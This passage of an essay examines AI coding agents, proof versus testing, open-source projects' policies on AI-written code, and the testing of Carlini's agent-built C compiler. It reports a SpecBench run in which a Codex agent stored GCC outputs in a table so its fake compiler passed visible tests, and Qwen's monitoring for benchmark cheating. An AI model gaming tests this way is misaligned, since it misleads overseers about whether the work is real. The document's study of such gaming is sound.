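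Kleppmann acknowledges that the remaining difficulty is writing the right specification. Suppose the hospital's developers prove that nobody without a staff login can read an appointment. The proof would hold even if every porter with a login could read every patient's psychiatric bookings. Writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand, but the developers still have to make the same decisions that made the access rules hard to test.

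Galois, a formal methods company, also believes AI is making proof abundant. Its essay *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* adds that verified systems are still mostly isolated from one another, and that engineers need ways to combine them. One component might be proven never to overrun its memory if it receives a length in bytes, while another, also proven correct, supplies the length in characters. The combined program can then fail even though both proofs are valid.

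### Where testing falls short

Tests only sample what a program does. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a machine trying a billion a second would need nearly 600 years to try them all. People who rely on testing respond that they should keep generating new inputs instead of rerunning a fixed list. Stenström had his parser read randomly generated pages, fixed each failure and added a test for it, and continued until 3 million pages ran without a crash.

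After 3 million clean runs, we can be 95% confident that the parser crashes on fewer than about one in a million pages of that kind. That is excellent for a personal project, but at that rate the library in the previous section's example, with 10 billion calls a day, could still fail 10,000 times a day. Showing that it fails less than once in a trillion calls would take about 3 trillion clean runs. A thousand machines, each running a thousand tests a second, would need five weeks. If each test took a second, as compiling and running a program easily can, they would need 95 years. These tests also don't cover inputs that an attacker would choose, or wrong results that don't cause a crash. Proof can help with both. Human-written code has the same problem and usually gets less testing than this.

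Test suites also tend to leave out speed, security and readability. In *Postgres in Rust*, Malis reports that the first version of his database that was written in idiomatic Rust and passed every test in the Postgres regression suite was about eight times slower than Postgres. Engineers can measure speed too, and Malis says he made the next version faster than Postgres. But Luu found that agents left to themselves are fairly bad at benchmarking. Engineers can also test known attacks, and Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors, but neither covers an attack that nobody has thought of.

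Readability has no agreed measure, but Kleppmann suggests that nobody would need to read code that has been proved to meet its specification, just as programmers don't read the machine code their compilers produce. The comparison holds only if the specification is complete enough to replace the source code. Programmers can ignore machine code because they can change the source and compile it again. If the specification leaves out much of what users rely on, someone will still have to read the program.

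An agent can also pass the tests without solving the problem. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 30 tasks ranging from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that each exercised one feature. Hidden tests combined those features in ways the written specification required. On one database task, an agent's program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from joining two tables.

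In a run with Codex on the C compiler task, the agent compiled the visible test programs with GCC and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept the fake one because it scored higher on the visible tests.

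Cases like that were rare. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between the two scores "reward hacking", but most of it came from parts that worked separately and failed when combined, which is closer to unfinished software than to cheating. The gap tended to be larger for larger programs and smaller for stronger models. The main models, GPT-5.2-Codex and Opus 4.6, were well behind the best models of late 2026, so current agents should do better.

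Someone who trusts good test suites can fairly object that these suites had few tests for the size of the programs. They averaged 59 visible tests, and the programs' reference versions averaged 19,500 lines, which is about one test per 330 lines. Willison's parser had more than one test per line. But adding harder visible tests had mixed effects, cutting the gap on one database task from 35 percentage points to 9, widening it by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changing it on several other tasks.

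Freshly generated tests are a better defence against memorised answers, because the output of a program that doesn't exist yet can't be stored in advance. Developers can also watch how an agent gets its result. When the Qwen team filtered out bad tasks and monitored its model for cheating during training, the share of benchmark tasks it solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved without cheating rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The team warns that no fixed check will keep working as models improve. Monitoring also doesn't reveal a requirement that nobody tested. For example, Carlini's compiler accepted many invalid C programs because its main test suite contained only valid ones.

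New features cannot be checked against an older implementation. "There is no test suite for an idea that does not exist," as Lattner puts it. Malis's project shows how much an existing program helps. Its clean-room rewrite failed while a mechanical translation of Postgres passed, as Feng observes in *Did AI Rewrite PostgreSQL in Rust?*. An agent adding a feature Postgres has never had would not have that help.

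It wouldn't lose all of it, though. The old tests still have to pass, and engineers can often find a rule that the new feature must satisfy. If an agent adds a new kind of database index, every query should return the same rows with the index switched on or off, and a fuzzer can compare the two on millions of queries. This works well for features that make an old task faster, but less well for a new query language, where the designers first have to decide what each query should mean.

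### Evidence that would favour one view

Opponents of this view worry about faults that tests miss, so a compiler that passes its tests doesn't settle the argument. More useful evidence would be how often changes turn out to be faulty after the usual checks. Researchers could take projects from all four cells of the table and compare how often changes of similar size by agents and by people later needed repair.

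If agents did about as well as people on compilers and converters but worse on dashboards and access rules, that would support assigning them work by how easily it can be checked. If they did worse than people on compilers despite the test suites, the case for keeping them to low-stakes code would be stronger. Agents and people have to be compared on the same project, because compilers tend to have more careful maintainers than dashboards and more users to report faults.

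Comparing different parts of one project would keep the stakes closer to equal. For example, the results of ordinary database queries are easy to test, but recovery from a power cut mid-write is much harder to test. If agents matched people on queries but did worse than them on recovery, ease of checking would be a likely reason. Recovery code is also harder to write, but this is true for people as well as agents.

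## The view that a person must understand and answer for the code

At the start of 2026, LLVM, the compiler project that Lattner founded, began requiring contributors to read whatever a model writes before asking anyone else to review it, and to be able to answer questions about it. They may use any tool, and the rule applies regardless of the stakes or the available tests. LLVM treats the contributor as the author even if an agent wrote every line.

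Explicit rules like this were still rare in early 2026. In *To Ban or not to Ban?*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) checked the 800 most-starred repositories on GitHub and found rules on AI contributions in only 37 projects. Following links from those projects brought the total to 67. Some of the 67 ban AI contributions, some allow them on conditions, and some apply their usual quality standards. The rules are good evidence of maintainers' concerns, though weaker evidence of the mistakes agents make.

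### What the projects allow

LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* says the maintainers acted because they had seen more nuisance contributions made with language models during 2025. Contributors must label work with a lot of generated content. Agents may not post code or review comments without a person's approval, and nobody may use AI on the easy issues that the project sets aside for newcomers to learn on. As a rule of thumb, the maintainers want the benefit of a patch to outweigh the effort of reviewing it, and they call a patch that fails this test "extractive".

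The Linux kernel's developers also hold a person responsible for the code, under rules released with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Every patch carries a "Signed-off-by" line, in which someone certifies their right to submit the code. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* allows only a human to add that line, and that person takes full responsibility for the patch. An "Assisted-by: LLM" line discloses the use of a model. The kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* also asks contributors to describe their prompts and tests. It lets each maintainer treat the patch like any other, ask for extra testing or reject it.

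Developers have disagreed about disclosing AI assistance. The "Assisted-by" line originally named the model and its version, which some developers saw as free advertising. In July, Corbet (2026, *coding-assistants*) circulated the shorter wording and noted that at least one maintainer was deleting the lines from patches before accepting them.

GCC's maintainers are stricter. Under GCC's *AI Policy*, adopted in July 2026 and due for review by the start of 2027, they decline any "legally significant" contribution that contains or derives from a model's output. GNU's *Legally Significant Changes* sets the threshold at about 15 lines of code or text, counted across everything a person has contributed, so someone who sends four 5-line patches has passed it. Renaming a variable in a hundred places doesn't count, because a regular series of repeated changes isn't significant for copyright. Tidying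 up a model's code by hand doesn't exempt it from the policy, according to Linuxiac's *GCC Adopts Policy Rejecting Significant AI-Generated Code*.

Test cases are exempt, whatever their length. A test for a compiler is usually a small program that reproduces a bug, and it stays separate from the compiler's own code. In *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it*, lechynte (2026) attributes the exemption to the fact that maintainers can delete a bad test much more easily than bad code. The exemption may also reflect habit. In a mailing-list exchange that Myers (2026) quotes, the developer Siddhesh Poyarekar remarked that the project had long taken tests from bug reports without worrying much about who owned the copyright.

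The *Code of Conduct* for Zig, a programming language with its own compiler, prohibits code and prose generated by a model, as well as the use of models for spelling, translation, brainstorming or finding bugs.

QEMU, which emulates one kind of computer on another, also used to ban AI-generated content. In May 2026, Bonzini (2026) proposed in *docs/devel* to allow it in tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. "Core code that other things depend on" would stay off-limits unless a maintainer agreed beforehand. The developers of systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux systems, dropped their requirement to label AI-assisted work, and one of them told critics of AI code, "There are only good PRs or bad PRs", as lechynte reports.

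| Project | AI-written work it accepts | Condition | Main stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM | Any | A person has read it, labels it and can answer questions | Reviewers' time, training newcomers |
| Linux kernel | Any, if the maintainer agrees | A person signs off; AI use is disclosed | Reviewers' time, trust |
| GCC | Test cases and small changes | A person understands it; AI use is disclosed | Copyright |
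| Zig | None | None | Training contributors, reviewers' time |
| QEMU (May 2026 proposal) | Tests, documentation, mechanical changes, small fixes | The author can explain it and takes responsibility | Copyright, reviewers' time |

### Which reasons concern the quality of the code

If an agent wrote a 200-line improvement to a compiler and supplied a machine-checked proof that it was correct, GCC and Zig would still decline it. LLVM's maintainers would probably be pleased, since they cite such a proof as a strong sign of a patch's value. The projects differ because they are trying to prevent different problems.

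Copyright raises two problems, whether or not the code works. A model may reproduce code that belongs to somebody else, which would leave the project open to a claim, or it may produce code that belongs to nobody. The US Copyright Office has concluded that copyright requires a human author, and that writing prompts probably isn't enough to make someone the author. GCC's developers enforce their licence, the GPL, through copyright, so code without an owner would weaken their position.

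Copyright explains why QEMU's proposal treats core code differently. If someone proves a copyright claim five years after the code is added, the project can remove a test in an afternoon, but hundreds of other files may by then rely on a core function. The more files rely on a function, the harder it is to remove, whether or not it has bugs.

QEMU's developers noticed that their reasons for the limit supported different rules. Peter Maydell asked why a single maintainer should be able to waive it. A maintainer can volunteer for extra review work, he argued, but the whole project bears the risk of having to remove tainted code. He was also the least keen on generated documentation, which the proposal allowed, because only a human reader will catch a mistake in a manual, while code at least has to compile and pass tests.

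The concern about reviewers' time has more to do with quality, but only indirectly. A reviewer can no longer assume that the person who sent a patch has thought through every line, so each patch takes longer to check. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, says AI contributions have "negative value" because of the review time they use, according to Slashdot's *Zig Bans AI Code Contributions Because They're 'Invariably Garbage'*. Even a correct patch can have negative value if three people spend a day checking it and hardly anyone needs it.

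Some maintainers do distrust the code itself. In June, Richard Biener told GCC's mailing list that models might be useful for completing half-finished changes but weren't ready to implement new compiler features, according to a digest of the list, GCC Newspaper's *Policy on use of LLM tools and bug fixes* (2026). Kelley goes further and calls AI contributions "invariably garbage". In a comment that Willison (2026) quotes, he says he can usually recognise them because a model's mistakes differ from a person's.

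Maintainers who judge AI code by the patches they recognise as AI-written see a biased sample, as lechynte points out. If a skilled programmer uses a model and sends in good work, nobody remarks on it. The systemd developer says that with Opus 4.8, GPT 5.5 or newer models, a competent programmer's AI-assisted code is indistinguishable from the rest. Kelley and the systemd developer can both be right about the code that reaches them, because Kelley is describing what strangers have sent to Zig, while the systemd developer is describing the work of competent people using recent models.

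### Contributor poker

Loris Cro, who looks after Zig's community, gives the most developed argument for an AI ban, and it would hold even if the AI-written patches were good. Maintainers often need more time to help a newcomer fix a patch than to write the change themselves. They help anyway, because a few newcomers go on to contribute a great deal. In *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban*, Cro (2026) calls this contributor poker because "you play the person, not the cards". His example is Frank Denis, whose work on Zig's cryptography library he considers invaluable.

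Invented numbers can illustrate the bet. Suppose a maintainer takes five hours to help a newcomer with a first patch but could have written the same change in two, so the project loses three hours on each newcomer. If one newcomer in ten becomes a regular who saves the team 100 hours, the project gains an average of ten hours per newcomer, for a net gain of seven. If only one in fifty of those who rely on a model stays and learns the codebase, the average gain falls to two hours, and the project loses a net hour per newcomer even if every patch is perfect.

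The argument depends on that difference in odds, and Cro's evidence for it is his experience with his own project, Zig. The project received patches that didn't compile, first-time submissions of 10,000 lines, and contributors who denied using a model but pasted its mistaken answers into the discussion. He accepts that this is misuse of the tool and that someone could in theory use a model and still be a good contributor. But Zig has more willing newcomers than it can help, so he would rather help those who don't use one.

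LLVM's maintainers share the concern about newcomers but respond more narrowly, by barring AI from issues meant for beginners. This keeps those issues as training for newcomers while letting experienced contributors use AI for work that would teach them nothing, such as fixing a typo.

Contributor poker hardly applies to such people. Torvalds is already a regular kernel contributor, so reviewing his AI-written patches isn't a bet on whether he will become one. An established team has already invested in its members, and it needs to know whether the patch is right and who will maintain it.

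The best-known test case doesn't clearly show that the ban kept a large improvement out of Zig. The developers of Bun, the JavaScript runtime, keep their own copy of the Zig compiler and made it compile Bun four times as fast. Willison (2026) recounts that the ban kept them from offering the change to Zig. But one of Zig's core contributors replied that the team would have turned the patch down anyway, because doing this part of compilation in parallel has consequences for the language itself, which they hadn't yet settled.

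Cro's other argument does apply to established teams. Zig expects contributors to stay responsible for their code for a while after it is merged, since faults often come to light later. A developer of HAProxy, which distributes traffic among servers, made a similar point in the GCC debate by asking who would answer bug reports on the code in three years. A team that has worked on a project for a decade can answer such reports much better than a stranger with a disposable email address, regardless of which of them used an agent.

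### How much there is to review

Maintainers complain of a flood of pull requests, and the figures partly support them. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied 294 widely used projects and used the trend from 2023 and 2024 to predict how many pull requests they would have received in 2025 without a surge in AI use. The projects together received about 520 more a week than predicted, a rise of 6.8%, or fewer than two extra per project. Some projects had a much larger increase. At Kibana, a tool for charting data, the weekly average went from 364 to 545.

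About 497 of the 520 extra pull requests came from people who contributed more than once. One-time contributors sent only about 25 more a week, but projects merged 18% less of their work than predicted, while the overall merge rate fell by only 1%. So reviewers were wasting more effort on newcomers, as Cro would expect, but most of the additional pull requests they had to read came from people the projects already knew.

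Afroz and colleagues had no comparison group and didn't identify which pull requests involved AI, so their estimates include the effects of anything else that changed in 2025. Some pull requests from late 2025 may also have still been open when the researchers collected the data, which would lower that year's merge rate.

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests from 2026 that maintainers had marked as "slop" or something similar in a title or label, and found 1,786. The monthly number rose from 62 in January to 342 in May and was still 335 in July. Only 76 of the repositories had any, and two Python libraries, Click and Transformers, had 42% of the total. The true number must be higher, because many maintainers close a bad patch without labelling it. Half of the marked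 pull requests changed 37 lines or fewer, and most were closed within three days.

Bug reports can be a heavier burden than patches. The maintainers of curl, a library that a huge number of programs use to transfer data, used to find that about one security report in six was valid. As AI-generated reports came in, this fell to one in twenty or thirty, so the maintainers had to read roughly three to five times as many reports to find a real flaw. They stopped offering rewards for reports in January 2026.

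In March, the Linux Foundation raised $12.5 million from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies to help maintainers deal with AI-generated code, according to heise's *AI Slop or better code*.

### Can review bear the weight?

In the Node.js project, an experienced and accountable contributor still created a large review load. He was a member of the technical steering committee, and he submitted a 19,000-line pull request that he had generated with Claude Code. More than 80 developers signed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions. If a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour, reading that patch once would take about 63 hours, or months for a volunteer with one free evening a week.

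LLVM's rule deals with part of this problem. If contributors really read everything before submitting it, agents would let each person submit more code than before, but no faster than that person can read it. The kernel's developers rely on the same restraint.

Maintainers can't see whether anyone has read the code, though. Contributors disclosed AI use in only 14% of the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues collected. Asking questions is a better check, but a contributor can pass each question to the model and send back its answer. *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) describes a discussion in which kernel developers already worried about this. Cro's team caught people doing it because the answers were wrong. As models improve, more of the answers will be right, and maintainers will find it harder to tell which contributors understand the code.

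AI reviewers offer maintainers some relief but also bring more work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared projects' workloads before and after they adopted the AI reviewer that GitHub introduced in 2025. Maintainers got through people's pull requests more efficiently, but they also received more pull requests, and those from bots took longer to review and merge. Over time, human contributions fell while the increase in bot contributions persisted. The paper concludes that the maintainers' burden grew overall. Among the 229 open-source practitioners whom Afroz and colleagues surveyed, 48% said they were likely to use an AI reviewer as a first filter. More favoured stricter automatic tests (73%) and checking that contributors understand what they submit (67%).

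Limiting review to what tests can't cover would help more, because reviewers catch problems that tests miss. *Beyond Crash-to-Patch* (2026) follows Linux bug fixes from the first crash report to the final patch. Many went through several versions because reviewers insisted on requirements that weren't in the report. For example, a fix might stop the crash but take locks in the wrong order, and only someone who knows the subsystem would object.

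Human review has never guaranteed correct code. *Learning From Developers* (2026) cites earlier findings that Linux kernel patches merged before version 5.8, released in 2020, introduced more bugs than they fixed. People wrote and reviewed those patches without coding agents. Review is probably adequate for a 20-line fix, the limit in QEMU's proposal, but a signature on a 19,000-line patch mostly establishes who has to deal with the consequences.

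### What would show that a reviewed patch is safe enough

For some changes, a submitter can provide evidence of correctness that doesn't depend on someone reading the code. LLVM's policy gives the example of a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler optimisation preserves a program's meaning. Suppose an agent proposes to replace division by two with shifting the binary digits one place to the right, which is usually faster. This works for 7 and −4, but for −3, division in C gives −1 and the shift gives −2. A reviewer may overlook this, but Alive2 would find a number for which the two results differ. The reviewer still has to decide whether a correct optimisation is worth having.

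The kernel's rules call for something similar for bugs. An AI assistant that finds a non-trivial bug must try to write a reproducer, a program that triggers the fault, and then show that the fix works. If it couldn't build or test the fix, it has to say so. This saves reviewers from arguing about bugs that don't exist. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (2026) describes ReproCue, a system in which agents turn an AI reviewer's written objections into reproducers that a maintainer can run. A reproducer shows that one fault is real and that the patch removes it, but it doesn't rule out new faults caused by the patch.

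QEMU's proposal requires the contributor to confirm that a new regression test fails without the fix and passes with it for the right reason. This condition would suit any project. An agent can easily write a test that passes with or without the fix, which is worse than no test because it looks like evidence that the fix works.

Researchers could test how reliable a reviewer's approval is by planting known faults in patches of different sizes, with the maintainers' consent, and counting how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers caught eight in ten faults in 100-line patches but only three in ten in 2,000-line patches, limiting patch size would do more good than requiring a promise to have read everything. Asking contributors to find the faults planted in their own patches would test whether they understand what they submitted, which a signature cannot prove.

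Kernel records could provide a slower check on real patches, because developers who fix a bug usually name the earlier change that introduced it. If AI-assisted patches had needed fixes about as often after several years as other patches of similar size in the same subsystem, the kernel's review would be good enough for them by its existing standard. This comparison requires reliable labels on AI-assisted patches, which is a practical reason not to delete the labels.

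## Can agents write a correct compiler from scratch?

Nobody vouches for the C compiler that Carlini's agents wrote in early 2026. Its README, *claudes c compiler*, has only one paragraph written by a human, who says "I do not recommend you use this code!" and warns that nobody has validated it for correctness. By early April, other programmers had done some of that validation by trying the compiler on a database, standard speed benchmarks and about 400,000 random programs.

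### How sixteen agents wrote the compiler

Carlini used the project to benchmark the whole Claude 4 series and find out where each model fails, not to replace GCC. He reports that earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce one that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't handle any large real program. The experiment he published on 5 February 2026 tested the next model, Opus 4.6.

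He asked for an optimising compiler, written in Rust with only the standard library, that worked like GCC, could build the Linux kernel, and could compile for several kinds of processor. He also specified parts of the design, such as an internal form of the program in which each variable receives a value only once, which makes many optimisations easier. The agents had to work out the details without internet access.

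Each of the sixteen agents worked on its own copy of the code. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file to a shared folder, with a name like "parse_if_statement". If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system rejected the later claim, and the second agent had to choose another task. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its own, uploaded the result and deleted its claim file. No agent was in charge, and most took the next obvious problem. Carlini gave a few of them standing jobs, such as merging duplicate code, making the compiled programs faster, or criticising the design as a Rust programmer would.

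Over two weeks, nearly 2,000 agent sessions produced a compiler of about 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000. Carlini thought that was a fraction of what writing the compiler himself would have cost.

### How GCC served as an oracle

The agents first worked through test suites, which were easy to divide because each agent could take a different failing test. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program, such as the SQLite database. But the kernel is a single huge program, so when the agents tried to compile it, all sixteen ran into the same fault, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's fixes.

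Carlini got around this by mixing two compilers. A compiler turns each source file into a separate file of machine code, and another program, the linker, joins these files together. The files can come from different compilers, so his test harness could do the following:

1. Choose most of the kernel's files at random and compile them with GCC.
2. Compile the remaining files with the new compiler, link everything and test the kernel.
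3. If the kernel works, look for the fault elsewhere, because it isn't in the files that the new compiler handled.
4. If the kernel fails, recompile some of the suspect files with GCC and test again, until few suspects remain.

If the new compiler miscompiles one of 256 files, the harness can find it by compiling half of them with GCC instead. If the kernel then works, the bad file is in that half; otherwise, it is in the other half. Repeatedly halving the remaining candidates this way identifies the file in eight tests. Because different agents had different random selections, they could work on different faults at the same time.

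Some bugs appeared only when the new compiler compiled two particular files together. Halving the set of suspect files can split such a pair and hide the bug, so the agents also had to search for combinations of files.

The method finds only faults that stop the kernel from working. A miscompiled driver for a device that the test machine doesn't have could go unnoticed. The method also depends on a compiler that people already trust. The agents wrote their compiler from scratch but debugged it with the help of one that people have been improving for decades.

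### What the compiler could do

The compiler built a bootable Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiled FFmpeg, which converts video, and the databases SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis. It could compile and run the game Doom. It passed 99% of tests on suites that include GCC's "torture" tests, which Zhao and colleagues count as more than 900 C programs.

Carlini lists several limits. An x86 processor starts Linux in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage has to fit into 32 kilobytes. The new compiler's version took up more than 60, so it relied on GCC for this part. The agents had only begun to write an assembler and a linker, which were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. Some programs didn't compile, and those that did ran more slowly than when compiled by GCC with its optimisations switched off. The compiler's own Rust code was reasonable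 but well below an expert's standard. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limits but didn't fully succeed. New features and bug fixes frequently broke what already worked.

Within hours of the release, a user reported that the README's example, a program that prints "Hello world", didn't compile on a fresh installation of Fedora or Ubuntu. The compiler couldn't find two standard header files, which contain declarations that most C programs need. In his review that month, Lattner listed three flaws: a toy code generator, a parser that recovers badly from errors, and system headers that the agents had hard-coded. He considered the hard-coded headers the most serious flaw, because they suggested that the compiler wouldn't generalise well beyond its tests.

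*CCC vs GCC* (2026) reports that in a test on 8 February, the new compiler compiled all 2,844 C files in one configuration of Linux 6.9 without an error. Linking then failed with about 40,800 undefined references, which the tester traced to wrong entries for two of the kernel's internal tables. Carlini's kernel may have booted because he used GCC's assembler and linker.

### A database that ran 737 times slower

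The same tester built SQLite with both compilers and ran 42 database operations on each version. Both returned the same results, but the version built by GCC with optimisation off took 10.3 seconds, while the new compiler's version took two hours and six minutes, or 737 times as long.

One query took nearly all of that time. It searches a table of about 100,000 rows for values that don't appear in a second table of about 10,000 rows, and took 7,432 seconds instead of 0.047. The other 41 operations together were only about ten times slower.

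The tester blames the 158,000-fold slowdown on the compiler's poor use of registers, the few very fast storage slots inside a processor. The compiled program keeps copying values out to memory and back, which the tester estimates makes each step of the query about four times slower. The program is also nearly three times as large, which could slow each step by another factor of two or three. The tester is wrong that these delays compound over a billion steps. If every step takes twelve times as long, so does the whole query, which leaves most of the slowdown unexplained.

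GCC's version of SQLite can't have taken a billion steps in 0.047 seconds, because that would be about 20 steps per nanosecond, several times the number of clock cycles a processor core has in that time. It probably looked each value up in an index, while the other version searched the whole second table repeatedly. If so, the agent-written compiler may have miscompiled a calculation that affects how SQLite searches for an answer but not which answer it finds. Comparing the query results, as the tester did, wouldn't reveal such a fault.

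Other programs slowed down much less. Gnanasekaran's *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler* reports results for a small program that simulates a simple computer. The new compiler's version ran 12% faster than GCC's with optimisation off, and 2.76 times slower than GCC's at a normal optimisation setting. So Carlini's statement about speed doesn't hold for every program.

Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, an April Fools' satire with real measurements, reports results for the eight programs in a standard benchmark that are written entirely in C. When built with Claude's compiler instead of GCC, they lost more than 70% of their performance on average, so a typical one took over three times as long to run. One of the eight, a version of GCC itself, crashed every time on an Arm processor and finished only some of its runs on x86. The crashes suggest that the compiler produced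 wrong code as well as slow code.

### Regehr's tests

Real programs test a compiler only on the kind of C that people usually write. The compiler researcher John Regehr (2026) leads a group that made two tools, Csmith and YARPGen, which generate random C programs full of unusual combinations. Each has found many hundreds of compiler bugs. YARPGen works out what each of its programs should print, but Csmith doesn't, so its users rely on differential testing, which compares a program's output under two compilers or two settings of the same compiler.

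According to results on GitHub, Carlini's compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. These results interested Regehr, who then ran YARPGen against the compiler in a loop. Whenever he found a miscompilation, he used another tool to shorten the program to a few lines, then asked Codex, running gpt-5.3-codex, to fix the fault and add a regression test. Codex could use GCC and LLVM for comparison but had no other guidance.

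After 11 fixes, YARPGen generated about 200,000 programs overnight without finding another miscompilation. Regehr then switched to Csmith, which also found none in another 200,000 programs overnight. He published the results on 2 March, less than a month after the compiler's release.

With 200,000 clean results, we can be 95% confident that the repaired compiler gets fewer than about one in 67,000 such programs wrong. Before the repairs, it got about one Csmith program in seven wrong. Regehr found the faults using only YARPGen, so the Csmith failures probably had the same few causes.

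One of the programs that the compiler got wrong divides 3,357,492,005 by 3. The program stores the larger number in an unsigned 32-bit integer, which can hold whole numbers from 0 to 4,294,967,295. The 3 is a "long", which has 64 bits on 64-bit Linux, so C's rules require the compiler to convert the larger number to 64 bits before dividing. The correct result is 1,119,164,001, because C drops the fraction.

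A signed 32-bit integer uses half of its bit patterns for negative numbers, so it can't go above 2,147,483,647. If a compiler treats the variable as signed, the bits for 3,357,492,005 instead represent −937,475,291, which is 3,357,492,005 − 4,294,967,296. Integer division by 3 then gives −312,491,763. The program prints the result as an unsigned 64-bit number, so a user would see 18,446,744,073,397,059,853. Regehr doesn't print the wrong output, so this calculation only illustrates the type of error.

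One of the 11 fixes corrected an error like this in division by a constant. The compiler wrongly assumed that many unsigned 32-bit values would fit into a signed 32-bit integer, so it could choose a faster division method that doesn't work for large values.

Lattner had doubted that the compiler could generalise, and Regehr agrees that this was a real risk. The agents could have fitted the compiler so closely to their tests that a few repairs would not have made it work on other programs. However, 11 repairs were enough for the part of C that Csmith and YARPGen cover. Regehr is sure that more bugs remain outside that part. The crashes that Chips and Cheese observed are consistent with this, though they may come from the version without the repairs.

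The repairs also needed someone who knows C. In one case, the shortened test program had undefined behaviour, so it had no correct output, and Codex's attempted fix went badly wrong. Regehr noticed this easily and threw the fix away, but a vibe coder might have kept it. He hasn't tried to understand the code, so he doesn't know whether the fixes he kept are good beyond passing the tests.

### Basic errors and optimiser bugs

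Regehr calls most of the bugs surface-level, the kind people make when they write a C compiler without reading the standard carefully. He doesn't think his group ever found a bug like these in GCC. They found perhaps one or two in Clang, LLVM's C compiler, but only because they started testing it very early in its development.

In mature compilers, random testing mostly finds faults in the optimiser. Suppose a loop reads the same memory address a thousand times. The optimiser can save 999 reads by moving the read in front of the loop, as long as nothing in the loop changes the value at that address. Proving that nothing does can be hard, because the loop might change the value through a different variable. A wrong conclusion may cause an error only after several other optimisations have rearranged the code.

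According to Codex's summaries, at least seven of the 11 bugs were also in optimisation steps. But ten of the 11 were caused by mishandling the size of an integer or whether it can be negative. One of the seven, for example, replaced 64-bit shifts with 32-bit ones without checking that the shift amount was still valid for the smaller size. Regehr's distinction is about what the compiler's author must understand, and integer conversions are among the first rules that anyone writing a C compiler must learn.

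The clean overnight runs therefore tested the easier part of the job. The compiler does very little optimisation, so there have been few opportunities for the kind of bugs found in GCC and Clang. In *CCC vs GCC*, asking for more optimisation produced a byte-for-byte identical file. Derek Jones, who spent much of his career writing commercial compilers, found code for a common optimisation that is supposed to stop a program from calculating the same value twice, but it had no effect on the machine code in a few tests.

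In *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, on the Shape of Code blog, Jones also tested parts of C that random programs and ordinary software seldom use. He took examples from his book on the C standard, including complex numbers and odd rules about where names are valid, and the compiler supported them. Its main weakness was that it accepted invalid programs, such as ones that do arithmetic on a whole record instead of a number. Jones suspects this is partly because of the training data, since nearly all published C code compiles. He points out that a free test suite covers all 80 of the relevant rules in the standard.

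Regehr still finds the compiler impressive at some level. He thinks many programmers couldn't write one as capable in six months. He recalls that George Necula expected to write a C front end, the part that reads and interprets the source code, in two weeks and was still fixing bugs a year later. But Regehr says the compiler "isn't even a useful prototype" for people who work on production compilers.

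### Does it matter that the model had seen other compilers?

The agents had no internet access, so Carlini calls the compiler a clean-room implementation, but Opus 4.6 had already learned from a great deal of published code. Lattner has no doubt that this included GCC and LLVM, and says Claude "effectively translated large swaths of them into Rust". The compiler's internal language has an instruction called GetElementPtr, LLVM's name for a step that calculates a memory address. Other people found that some of the compiler's header files and utility code closely resemble existing code.

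Jones searched elsewhere for some of the compiler's comments and found no matches. Both men could be right, since the comments wouldn't match if the model had translated an existing design into another language and written new comments for it.

For someone who only wants a working C compiler, the source of its design matters for copyright but not for correctness. The source matters more to anyone who hopes that agents could write a compiler for a language that doesn't have one. Regehr gives the many C compilers in the training data as a reason to be less impressed, and notes that models are very good at transferring ideas from one programming language to another.

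Existing compilers don't fully explain the result, though. Earlier Opus 4 models had presumably learned from GCC and LLVM too, but could barely produce a working compiler. The finished compiler also had basic errors that GCC doesn't, so the agents weren't simply copying it.

A student project shows how hard it is to rule out memorisation. Xiaomi had its model MiMo-V2.5-Pro write a compiler in Rust for SysY, the small language used in a course at Peking University. The model took 4.3 hours to do what usually takes a student several weeks, and its compiler passed all 233 of the course's hidden tests. The first version that compiled passed 59% of the tests, according to The Decoder. Hidden tests prevent an agent from fitting its program to the answers, but they don't show whether it has seen a solution before. MaxXing had already published an example compiler for the same course, *Kira (Rust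 version)*.

A compiler for a new language is a better test. *Jasper rough cut* (Lavena, 2026) describes how agents are building one for Jasper, a language Luis Lavena is designing. In September 2026 the agents made 459 commits at a cost of $1,398, and Lavena worked on it for about two hours a day. But the agents have something to imitate, because Jasper borrows a lot from Crystal, an older language in which the compiler is also written.

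But Jasper differs from Crystal in places. Programmers can pass a piece of code to a method, which may run it at once or store it for later. In Crystal, they have to read the whole method to find out which. Lavena decided that in Jasper the method's first line should show this. The agents could not have got that decision from an existing compiler, and they cannot use one to check that they have implemented it correctly in every case. His work is good evidence that agents can help build a compiler for a new language if someone keeps making the decisions.

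### Compilers by newer models

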